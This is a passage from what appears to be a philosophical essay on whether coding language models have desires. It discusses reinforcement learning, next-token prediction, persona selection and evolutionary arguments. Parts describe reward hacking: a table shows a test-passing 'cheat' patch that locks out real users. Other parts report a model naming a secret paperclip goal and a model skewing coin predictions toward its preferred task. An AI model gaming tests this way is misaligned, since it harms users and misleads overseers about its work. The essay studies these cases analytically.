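A stricter view, called representationalism, holds that a desire must be a state inside the system that represents what is desired, so the right behaviour isn't enough. A stored sentence is a candidate that is unusually easy to see. Finding such a state in a network's weights or activity is much harder. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that the usual methods of matching internal patterns to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and they would start from behaviour instead.

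Behaviour can reveal something about how a system is organised inside. Dung distinguishes habitual control, in which a system has learned that certain actions are good in certain situations, from goal-directed control, in which it represents separately how good an outcome is and which actions lead to it. Psychologists test for the difference in animals by making an outcome less valuable. For example, they might teach a rat to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, make that food unappealing. If the rat presses less when it returns, before it has tasted the food there again, it was pressing for the food. If it keeps pressing as before, it was probably following a habit. Similarly, we could tell a coding system that the test suite is obsolete and that nobody cares about its result any more. A system under habitual control would keep trying to get the suite to pass.

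On the more demanding hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If computers can't have conscious experiences, no coding model has desires in this sense, however persistently it works. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could have a moral desire that moves them to act out of duty without any pleasure. This isn't very convincing, because a hedonic theorist can say that this person acts without desiring to. Their example of visiting aliens is better, since we could plausibly learn from the aliens' behavior that they had desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious.

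### Why Butlin singles out reinforcement learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that whether a system has a goal depends on how it came to behave as it does. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of agency. A bird has a visual state that correlates with red pellets, and it learns to peck when in that state, partly because of the correlation. Dretske counts this pecking as an action. Butlin's counterexample is AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels images. AlexNet has internal patterns that correlate with pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" because of the correlation. It meets Dretske's conditions but has no goal. Its function is to classify images, just as the heart's is to pump blood, and the heart has no goal either.

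Butlin argues that AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value, whereas an agent learns to do things because of what they make possible later. AlexNet couldn't learn this because in supervised learning the feedback gives the correct output for each input separately, and the output doesn't affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, each action affects the next situation, and the feedback is a reward that may come much later.

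One of his examples is Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate part of the way along the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose a system working on the login ticket reads the login file, which earns nothing, and then writes a patch that passes the tests, which earns 1 and ends the run. Let γ be 0.9, and let each update cover half of the error.

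| | Estimated value of reading the file | Estimated value of patching after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After run 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After run 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After run 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

Reading the file never earns a reward itself, but it gains value because it leads to a situation where a reward is available. If patching without reading the file had an estimated value of 0.3, the estimated value of reading first would exceed that on the third run.

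The reinforcement learning for coding models described earlier scores whole attempts and makes everything in the better ones more likely. This is closer to Monte Carlo control, which averages the total reward following each action. Butlin thinks this method is enough for agency too, because an action's consequences still affect what the system learns to do.

Supervised fine-tuning isn't enough to make a model want something. Butlin imagines training a network to copy every choice of a reinforcement learning agent. The copy behaves identically, but he denies that it is an agent, because consequences shaped its behaviour only through the choice of training data. The ticket-to-code model is a close match, since the developer added `.strip()` so that people could log in, and the model learned to add it because the developer had. Butlin also denies that pretrained language models are agents. When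 they generate text, each token they produce becomes part of their next input, but this never happens in training, so they can't learn to exploit it.

The case of a model trained by reinforcement learning to write a single patch is less clear. Butlin excludes systems for "bandit" problems, in which the learner chooses among options with different rewards and its choice never changes the situation. Writing a patch looks like a bandit problem if we count the whole patch as one action. But if we count each token as an action, every action changes the next input and the score comes at the end, as in a game. Counting tokens seems closer to Butlin's reasoning, since he requires training in which outputs affect later inputs, and some way of evaluating whole sequences.

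Butlin thinks a system trained this way remains an agent after its weights stop changing, because its history still explains its outputs. Kenton and colleagues disagree, and generally assign the agency to the training process. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't immediately be an agent. That is hard to believe. On his account, two coding systems could also have exactly the same weights and do exactly the same things forever, yet only one would have goals. If we attribute wants in order to predict behaviour, a difference in history adds nothing once we know the weights. History matters more if we are asking what counts as success for the system, which is closer to Butlin's concern. He also says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

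### Agency in five dimensions

Dung doesn't think one property can do all this work, and rates systems on five:

- Goal-directedness, at its lowest level, means seeking out certain states in many situations and maintaining them against disturbance. All living things have it, including bacteria.
- Autonomy is the ability to start acting without someone else's prompting and, at a higher level, to rely on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
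- Efficacy means affecting the world without a human in between.
- Planning covers long-term plans and, at a minimum, the learned sensitivity to instrumental value that Butlin requires.
- Intentionality means acting for reasons, which may require the ability to reflect on those reasons and reject them.

A system with no goal-directedness scores zero on every dimension. Dung attributes one goal to large language models, accurate text prediction, and notes that ChatGPT does nothing until someone writes a prompt. A language model on its own also lacks efficacy, since it only produces text for somebody else to act on. A harness adds efficacy by executing the text. It doesn't add much autonomy if a person assigns every ticket, but a developer could have the harness pick up new tickets by itself, which suggests that autonomy in this sense can be easy to add.

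### Goals of one's own

Someone who accepts all of this may still feel that the goal of fixing the login belongs to whoever filed the ticket. On this view, a system wants something only if the goal is its own and matters to it. Currie argues along these lines in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, saying that ChatGPT lacks emotions and human-like beliefs and desires, so it has no perspective for us to take up.

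Having goals that come from outside doesn't disqualify a coding model from wanting something. Genes, parents and advertisers all shape what people want, and a plumber fixes a particular leak because a customer rang. If a goal were someone's own only when nobody else put it there, humans would have very few. Dung holds that an account of agency shouldn't exclude a system in advance because of its origin, whether that is natural selection or a designer's intentions.

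But the plumber differs from the model in other ways. She has wants that outlast the job, such as getting paid, and she would refuse to connect a drain to the drinking water. We can look for something similar in a coding model by replacing the login ticket with one that asks for the opposite, a change to lock out everyone whose address ends in a space. If the model makes this change just as readily, it has no login goal beyond the ticket. If it objects, or leaves those users a way to get in, something it learned in training has persisted despite the new instruction. In this sense, a want can be more or less one's own, even if it has outside causes.

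Reflection is another possible sign that a desire belongs to someone. A person who considers a desire and decides to keep it has made it their own, wherever it came from. This is hard to test in language models. People have written many paragraphs endorsing goals, so a model can easily write one for any goal. Its endorsements are better evidence of reflection if it also stops pursuing a goal after concluding that the goal is bad.

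The objection about outside causes doesn't defeat the requirement that a goal matter to the system, because failing to fulfil a desire that came from your parents can still hurt. It is still disputed whether mattering requires feeling, as in the hedonic theory, or only endorsement on reflection.

Here are the verdicts for the login ticket. Most are inferences from the accounts, and several depend on how a particular model behaves.

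| Account | Model answering once | Same model in a harness |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural want | Barely: it meets no obstacle outside its own text | Yes, if it keeps working towards the fix after failures |
| Intentional stance | Doubtful: imitation predicts its patch about as well | Yes, if the goal predicts its different attempts better |
| Inner state with the role of desire | Weak: the ticket guides only one piece of writing | Stronger: the ticket guides searches, edits and retries |
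| Butlin, after supervised training only | No | No, even if it recovers from every failure |
| Butlin, after reinforcement learning | Probably, if each token counts as an action | Yes, if training covered whole runs |
| Dung's dimensions | Some goal-directedness, no efficacy | More efficacy and perhaps some planning |
| Hedonic theory | Only if it can feel pleasure | Only if it can feel pleasure |
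| Goals of its own | Little sign of any in a single patch | Only if something outlasts the ticket |

The accounts disagree most about a model that has had only supervised training but recovers from failures when run in a harness. Such a model has a behavioural want but, on Butlin's account, no goal. The behavioural want probably matters more to anyone working alongside the model, because it determines whether the model will try another way round a blocked command.

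### Which wants matter morally

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. A neighbour's window has no moral status, because smashing it is wrong only on the neighbour's account. According to Dung, the dominant view is that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. Butlin writes in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that sentience is arguably sufficient for moral status and possibly necessary. If it is necessary, a coding system that persists with a ticket has no moral status unless it is also sentient.

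Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a system may be able to want things without being conscious. According to desire-satisfaction theories of wellbeing, someone's life goes better when they get what they want. If such a theory is right and desire doesn't require consciousness, then some existing language agents have lives that can go well or badly. They don't claim to have proved this, but they conclude that we are uncertain enough to need to rethink how we treat these systems.

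The combination implies that a successful patch for the login ticket could be good for the running system and that cancelling the ticket halfway could be bad for it. It also seems to make wellbeing very easy to manufacture. A developer could start a million agents whose only goal is to print "hello", and satisfy them all in a second. Someone who finds that absurd can reject either half of the combination, by denying that a stored goal is a desire or by saying that satisfying a desire benefits only a being to whom it matters. Dung makes the related point that goal-directedness is necessary for having interests based on agency but doesn't make those interests matter morally.

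Some philosophers try to base moral status on a stronger kind of agency that still doesn't require consciousness. Dung describes the idea without committing himself to it. A being that reflects on its interests and endorses them cares about them, and that care might be what makes the interests matter morally. Long-term planning might matter too, since part of what makes death bad is that it cuts off long-term goals. But Dung adds that an interest doesn't start to matter just because it concerns the distant future. So a coding system's two-year plan for rewriting the login code would matter morally only if the system cared about the plan, in whichever sense of caring turns out to be the right one.

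## The view that a language model only predicts the next token

Many people think a language model only predicts the next token, so they would see no need to compare theories of desire before rejecting the claim that it wants anything. If they're right, a ticket-to-code model isn't trying to fix the login even when it writes a good patch.

### Why prediction can look like the whole story

The simplest argument for this view starts from the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning rewards the model only for matching the developer's tokens, not for fixing the problem in the ticket, such as a failed login. The model therefore learned to predict what people would write, which isn't the same as wanting what they wanted.

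In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022), an AI researcher at Imperial College London, gives the example of a model that completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". He thinks we are really asking the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text, even though we seem to be asking about the history of space flight. Knowing which words are likely to come next is different from knowing a fact. For example, someone can know that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle", even though "Twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact. On this view, when we give a model the login ticket, we are asking which patches tend to follow tickets like it.

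In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the more ambitious argument that a system trained only on text can't learn how expressions relate to anything outside the text. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that match an expression e with a communicative intent i, which is what someone uses the expression to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e, but training text contains only the expressions.

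In Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands chat through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns and eventually replaces one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions, it can only send vague praise, because it does not know what a coconut is. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

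Later models answer questions like this much better, but that doesn't refute the argument, because its defenders can say that good answers don't require understanding. Bender and Koller themselves say they would consider concluding that accurate translation doesn't require understanding either language if models trained on unpaired texts ever translated as well as models trained on translated pairs. But defended this way, the argument predicts very little about what a model can do.

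In another thought experiment, closer to the ticket-to-code model, they imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any program's inputs or outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. They think it would fail because code alone doesn't contain information about how to run it. They concede that real GitHub code includes unit tests, which specify what a function should return for a given input, but they think a model could use these only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them.

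That condition seems unnecessary. A test might read `assert clean("a@b.com ") == "a@b.com"`, and a model that has learned what `clean` does will predict the end of the line better than one that hasn't. So the next-token loss already rewards some knowledge of what code does. Bender and Koller also exempt training data that specify how pieces of text are related, and a ticket paired with its patch is arguably such data. Reinforcement learning that runs the tests gives a model more to learn from than text alone.

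Alison Gopnik, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that language models are cultural and social technologies rather than intelligent agents. Farrell explains the view in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, published in Programmable Mutter. An earlier article by Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik compares the models to writing, print and libraries, which help people pass on what others have learned. Children experiment and discover new causal relationships, while a language model relies on a compressed summary of what people have written. Farrell and Shalizi add a comparison with markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce something very complicated to a simpler form that people can use.

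Farrell's account fits a ticket-to-code model that answers once, because the model lets one programmer draw on what thousands of others have learned about stray spaces. The account fits less well once the model can run code. In a harness, the model can add a line that prints the email address, run the program and check whether the space is still there, which is a small experiment. The account relies on the lack of feedback from physical reality to learning. A sandbox gives feedback only from software, but that is the feedback that matters for a login bug. A cultural technology could also be an agent, since teachers transmit culture and also want things.

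Shanahan is cautious about applying the word "belief" to language models, but in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) he denies having meant that a model is *just* a predictor. He thinks whether the word is appropriate depends on the system. A model on its own does nothing until a program runs it. A simple chatbot can respond to a user, but it can't look at a pot to see whether it is full of water. Shanahan thinks the word becomes more appropriate as systems gain the ability to take in images, run Python code or control a robot, because we ordinarily use it for creatures that change what they do after finding something out. By this standard, it is more appropriate for a coding model that reads a failed test and rewrites its patch than for a simple chatbot.

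### What training for prediction can produce

The argument from the training objective assumes that a system trained to predict only predicts. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that this confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution favoured reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproducing. Similarly, a model shaped by prediction needn't do anything like calculating which word usually comes next, and researchers who have looked inside models have found much stranger mechanisms.

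Alexander also makes a closer comparison, with a neuroscience theory called predictive coding, which holds that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. A child might learn to add partly because adding helps them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Alexander calls this kind of learning a "very close (not exact)" analogue of next-token training. If he is right, humans are predictors too, so being a predictor can't rule out thinking.

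Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain this theory explains. Few doubt that brains make predictions, but it is harder to show that they learn mainly by reducing prediction error, and they also learn from rewards. A well-known objection to the strongest versions of the theory is that someone who only wanted to avoid surprises could sit in a dark, silent room, yet people get hungry and bored and leave. Defenders answer that evolution gave us built-in expectations of food and warmth, which we act to fulfil. But an expectation we act to fulfil is very close to a desire, so these wants come from evolution rather than from learning to predict.

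The comparison also fails because a child can change what she sees next by turning her head, while a model's outputs can't change the existing text used in pretraining. A reader commenting at Astral Codex Ten raises a related objection, that prediction leaves out the motive for producing a particular token.

Alexander's main point doesn't depend on predictive coding, though, because the distinction between what shaped a system and what the system does holds even if that theory is false. His point shows that training for prediction doesn't rule out wants, but it gives no reason to expect them, since human wants may come from parts of us that do something other than predict.

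Predicting the next token can require difficult reasoning. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before giving an original answer. A model that could reliably predict such answers would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

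Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Anyone can write "8051 = 83 × 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factorise 8051 to predict what follows. Predicting the fix for a ticket is often harder in the same way. The developer who added `.strip()` may have spent an hour running the program and printing variables, while a model in supervised fine-tuning has to infer the bug from the ticket and the file alone.

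This shows that training on human text doesn't limit a system to human ability, but not how good any particular model is. Suppose a rock, paper, scissors player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in an unbreakable code. Perfect play would require breaking the code, yet a player who ignores it still wins a third of the time. A model can likewise reach a fairly low loss without doing the hardest things that would lower it further, and doing them wouldn't necessarily make it want anything.

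### Choosing each token without regard to later ones

Even an excellent predictor could lack an agent's tendency to choose actions for their later effects. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a pure predictor as myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier to predict.

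A small calculation shows why supervised fine-tuning encourages this. Suppose that 70% of developers would begin the new line of the login patch with a token that could lead almost anywhere, while 30% would begin with a token that always continues in the same way. A model that was trying to make its later predictions easy would favour the second token. If it gives the true probabilities, its expected loss at this position is

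−0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.61

If it raises the predictable token to 0.9, the expected loss is

−0.7 log 0.1 − 0.3 log 0.9 = 1.64

It gets nothing in return, because the training program supplies the developer's real token next, whatever the model predicted.

A myopic model can still prepare for later text. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) points out that training adjusts the computation on all the tokens of a long sequence together. So gradient descent can make the network compute something at the word "space" in the ticket because this helps predict `.strip` hundreds of tokens later. Preparing in this way is different from choosing an output for its effect on later text.

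A myopic model's text can also look far-sighted. Python programmers write `import re` at the top of a file because they plan to search for text patterns further down. A model predicting their code will write `import re` too, but the foresight in its output comes from the programmers. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this when they say they don't expect a pure predictor to turn the world into a supercomputer for making better predictions, unless it is predicting an agent that would.

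Yudkowsky and Soares think that training for prediction would eventually produce steering anyway. They argue that a good predictor has to direct its attention to the relevant parts of a problem, and that scientists often make better predictions by running experiments. The argument about attention is plausible, but it concerns steering inside the network. A model can't run experiments during pretraining, so the other argument doesn't apply there.

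We also can't be certain from a low loss that a model is a pure predictor. Hubinger and colleagues list other possibilities, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and an agent that wants a low loss. All of these might give much the same outputs during training. They are more hopeful about getting a pure predictor than a system with some other goal that we choose, because prediction is a simple objective, but this argument is only about likelihood.

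### Characters that want things

A model that predicts human writing has to predict what people with goals write. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) call the model, together with the program that picks its tokens, a simulator, and the characters in its text simulacra. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, as Hamlet does, but in their view the simulator has neither, and it isn't using the characters for purposes of its own.

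The simulator doesn't have to settle on one character either. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a game of 20 questions in which a chatbot "thinks of" an object and a person tries to guess it. If the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. Unless it wrote an object down somewhere, it never chose one. They think of characters in the same way, as a probability distribution over everyone who fits the text so far.

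A ticket-to-code model doesn't predict the patch of any particular developer. The login ticket fits a careful programmer who would clean up addresses throughout the project, a hurried one who would change a single line, and one who would just reword the error message. Each new token makes some of these programmers less likely. If we ask the model afterwards why it used `strip()`, the reason it gives may change when we regenerate the answer.

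The programmers whose code a model learns to predict had aims, and the model may need to represent those aims to predict well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model continuing a story in which Linda asks David for a reference and David writes a lukewarm one because he wants the job himself. To write this, the model has to keep track of David's ambition, but the ambition is the character's and not the model's. Similarly, a ticket-to-code model could represent a developer's aim of letting people log in without having that aim itself.

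We could look for the difference by saying in the prompt that the patch comes from a trainee whose fixes usually failed review. A pure predictor should write a worse patch, because such a trainee probably would have. A system that wanted people to be able to log in would still write the best patch it could.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the idea of role-play to guard against mistaking fluent first-person text for an inner life, but leaves open whether artificial minds are possible. Shanahan and colleagues, writing about models without reinforcement learning, concede that the distinction between playing an agent and being one looks "a little moot" once the role-play has real effects. If a harness runs everything a character writes, and the character keeps finding ways round failed tests, the whole system has a behavioural want even if the network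 itself has none.

Marks and colleagues extend this picture to models that have had further training. According to their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose the network starts with even odds that the Assistant is a careful or a careless programmer, and a careful one is twice as likely to write each training patch. The odds that the Assistant is careful are then 2 to 1 after one patch and 32 to 1 after five. Because carefulness isn't specific to code, this could explain why training on code sometimes changes how a model behaves in unrelated conversations.

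Some of their evidence also shows why we shouldn't take a model's statements about its goals at face value. When researchers started the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models, with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed the phrase with making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that the model's training had rewarded that goal. The idea probably came from its pretraining text.

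They are less sure whether the Assistant explains all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off to pursue its own goals. They also describe a middle possibility, where a simple mechanism learns to switch between characters. If a company trained a model to keep users talking, this mechanism might pick whichever character held users' attention, even if none of the characters had that aim.

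Two observations make the extremes look less likely. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting and continued the text as part of a data file, much as a pretrained model might. A model with steady goals of its own would probably have shown some sign of them. In the second, a user's message said that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks the model had to do, and the model predicted how the coin would land. Across 50 versions, the pretrained model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%. After further training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the side that led to the task it preferred, and in one version it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

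A network that only predicted the next token would have no reason to expect coins to land in the Assistant's favour. The Assistant's preferences might be influencing everything the network writes, or the network might have taken on those preferences itself. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations show which explanation is right.

### When the output stops being a prediction

Kelsey Piper argues in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) that chatbots aren't simply next-token predictors, because prediction is only the first stage of their training. Later stages train them to follow instructions and give answers people approve of. One reader objected that models are next-token predictors at every stage, since later training only shifts the probabilities.

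The reader is right that the mechanism for producing text stays the same after reinforcement learning, but this training can stop a model's probabilities from being predictions. They are predictions if they estimate how often some kind of text occurs. Not every probability is a prediction. For example, a loaded die has a probability of landing on six without predicting anything.

Suppose developers given the login ticket would write one of three patches, and the only test tries to log in as `test@example.com` with a space at the end. Reinforcement learning gives a patch a reward of 1 if it passes the test and 0 if it fails.

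| Patch | Passes? | Share of developers | Best probabilities with a penalty | Best probabilities without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the space before looking up the address | Yes | 60% | 90.5% | Any share, as long as the two passing patches add up to 100% |
| Remove the space after looking up the address | No | 39% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Let the test address in without looking it up | Yes | 1% | 1.5% | Whatever remains |

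In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is lowest when the model's probability for each patch matches the share of developers who would write it. With reinforcement learning and no penalty, the highest-scoring model never writes the patch that fails. This is a bad prediction of developers, because 39% of them would write that patch, but the score doesn't depend on what developers would do. For the same reason, the honest fix and the cheat get the same score.

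Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If p₀ is a patch's original probability, r is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best probability is proportional to p₀ × exp(r/β). The table uses β = 0.5. As β shrinks towards zero, the probabilities approach 98.4% for the honest fix and 1.6% for the cheat. These are the correct probabilities for which patch the developer wrote, given that it passed. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat this kind of training as a possible way to condition a predictor, which means getting it to predict text on the assumption that something is true. They are less certain that models trained on human feedback are still best understood as predictors.

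Yudkowsky and Soares say that after this kind of training, a model's outputs steer as well as predict. In their example, ChatGPT is partway through a dirty joke that would most likely end in a swear word. It may well find another punchline, because its training discouraged swearing. We could still describe this as predicting a character who avoids swearing, but that description becomes less useful as training rewards things that no such character would do.

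Reinforcement learning also removes the reason for ignoring later tokens, because it scores the whole patch. A model can therefore learn to begin a line in a certain way because of what that makes possible later. Butlin requires an agent to have this sensitivity to instrumental value.

Behaviour learned this way needn't come from a human-like character. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random starting weights have reached superhuman level at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without imitating human games. They expect language models to reuse characters from pretraining where they can, because adapting an existing ability is easier than learning a new one. But they also think much more reinforcement learning would create more opportunities for goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any character.

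After supervised fine-tuning, the login patch is an estimate of what some developer would write, and it works because developers wanted people to be able to log in. With enough reinforcement learning, the model may write a patch that no developer would have written. It writes that patch because similar ones passed their tests, so if the model has an aim of its own, that aim is more likely to be passing tests than helping people log in. A model that had learned to aim only at passing tests would have no reason to avoid the cheat in the table, which accepts the test address but locks out every real user whose address has a stray space.

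## The argument from human evolution

Natural selection can't plan, yet it produced people who can write software. Supporters of the hill-climbing claim take this as proof that blind search by small improvements can produce general intelligence, and many of them extend the conclusion to neural networks:

1. Natural selection is local search without foresight.
2. Natural selection produced human general intelligence.
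3. Gradient descent is local search that is no weaker in the relevant respects.
4. So gradient descent can produce general intelligence.

The first two premises are enough for the hill-climbing claim. Extending the conclusion to language models depends on the comparison between natural selection and gradient descent, and most of the disagreement is about that comparison.

### Where the argument comes from

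The argument is older than language models. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes a version from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that if evolution produced human-level intelligence, we can probably produce it too, "before long", by which he means within centuries. People have intelligence and forethought, which evolution lacked, so they should be much faster. He then adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to the claim about evolution, so that anyone who thinks evolution needed divine help or extraordinary luck has to reject that claim openly. He lists machine learning and artificial evolution as separate routes to human-level AI and doesn't rule out either, so his argument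 isn't about gradient descent in particular.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. In one, evolution's success without foresight shows that producing intelligence isn't extremely hard, so engineers will probably find some way to do it. In the other, engineers rerun evolution on a computer. Both versions assume that human intelligence wasn't extremely hard for evolution to produce.

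Yudkowsky compares natural selection directly with gradient descent. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished essay by a critic, describes the comparison as matching genes to a network's weights and the environment of an organism's ancestors to the training data. Yudkowsky uses the comparison mainly to argue about what a trained mind would want.

Natural selection fits the description of blind local search fairly well. It can't preserve a harmful mutation in anticipation of a later one that would make it useful. Most of its steps are small, although Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* mentions exceptions, such as the duplication of a whole chromosome in a single generation. Harmful mutations can also spread by luck in small populations. Neither exception involves foresight, and the lack of foresight is the part of the description that matters most here.

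### The observer selection effect

A species must have evolved intelligence to ask how hard intelligence is to evolve, so its own existence may not be evidence about the odds. This is called the observer selection effect. Whether intelligent life evolves on nearly every planet that has life or on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, anyone who asks the question will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet.

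Whether this damages the argument depends on what "can" means. If it only means "isn't impossible", one planet where evolution got lucky is enough. But in that sense, choosing a network's weights at random can also produce general intelligence, provided that some setting of the weights would give it. The conclusion is useful for understanding gradient descent only if "can" means something like "with a feasible amount of search", and then it matters how lucky our ancestors were.

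Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules using a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who exist. Everyone has a low room number after heads, but only 1% do after tails, so if your number is low, you should favour heads by 100 to 1. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails is then 100 times likelier than heads before you see your room number, and seeing a low number brings the odds back to even.

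The conclusion about evolution depends heavily on which rule we choose. If we start with even odds between the two kinds of universe, the Self-Indication Assumption favours easy intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, because so many more planets would have observers like us. Even evidence of a trillion trillion to one against easy intelligence would hardly matter. It is hard to believe that we can settle a question in biology without looking at any organisms. The rule also makes us certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, as long as we initially gave that any chance. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, if the group is all evolved intelligent beings, our existence doesn't change the odds, so we need other evidence.

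### Octopuses and hard steps

Octopuses provide some evidence, because humans could have existed without them, so the observer selection effect doesn't guarantee that octopuses would be clever. Their last common ancestor with us was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory and tool use separately from us, and crows and elephants also became clever independently. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without any training.

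Evolving this level of intelligence from simple nervous systems therefore seems unlikely to take extraordinary luck. Shulman points out in lecture slides that this leaves several possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from that level, or the last stretch from crow to human may be very hard. The worm's nervous system may also, by luck, have been easy to extend.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued that the timing of evolution is also evidence against the idea that intelligence evolves easily. If intelligence typically took much less time to evolve than it did on Earth, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. There is also no obvious reason for the typical time to be close to a planet's habitable lifetime, so it is probably much longer, which would make us lucky.

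But the same reasoning limits how many strokes of luck there were. Call a step "hard" if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps in a row within time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that complete them all within their habitable lifetime T, the share that finish by time t is therefore

(t / T)ⁿ

Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce humans and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so t / T is 4.5 / 5.6, or about 0.80.

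| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth did |
|---|---|
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 100 | About 3 in 10 billion |

Shulman and Bostrom report a nearly identical figure for seven steps, 21%, from the economist Robin Hanson. If there had been hundreds of hard steps, the last would almost always have come much closer to the deadline. The model also implies that at most one hard step has probably occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

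This moderately supports the argument from evolution, but it doesn't show that intelligence was easy to evolve. The model limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was, so a single step could have been extremely unlikely. An AI developer can ignore that step if it was the origin of life, but may have to solve the same problem if it was something about how neurons work.

### How much search it took

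Even if our ancestors weren't especially lucky, natural selection had a very large number of organisms to work with. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how powerful a computer would have to be to repeat the relevant part of evolution. They put the number of neurons alive at any one time at about 10²⁵, roughly a tenth of them in insects. To repeat a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer would have to simulate these neurons a billion times faster than real time. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 arithmetic operations per simulated second, so the computer would have to perform 10³⁷ operations per second.

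Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the neurons are, although their starting figures seem to put the lower end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years, and at that rate reaching 10³⁷ would have taken about 140 years.

Much of evolution's search had nothing to do with intelligence. Immune systems and parasites evolved in response to each other, for example, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. A designer could avoid much of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether that would reduce the search by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 5 would leave the project hopeless, while a reduction of 25 would bring 10³⁷ down to 10¹², which a laptop can manage.

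The estimate is for repeating evolution. Gradient descent works differently, so the estimate doesn't set a minimum for it, and we can't infer from evolution's success how much gradient descent would need.

### Genes build learners

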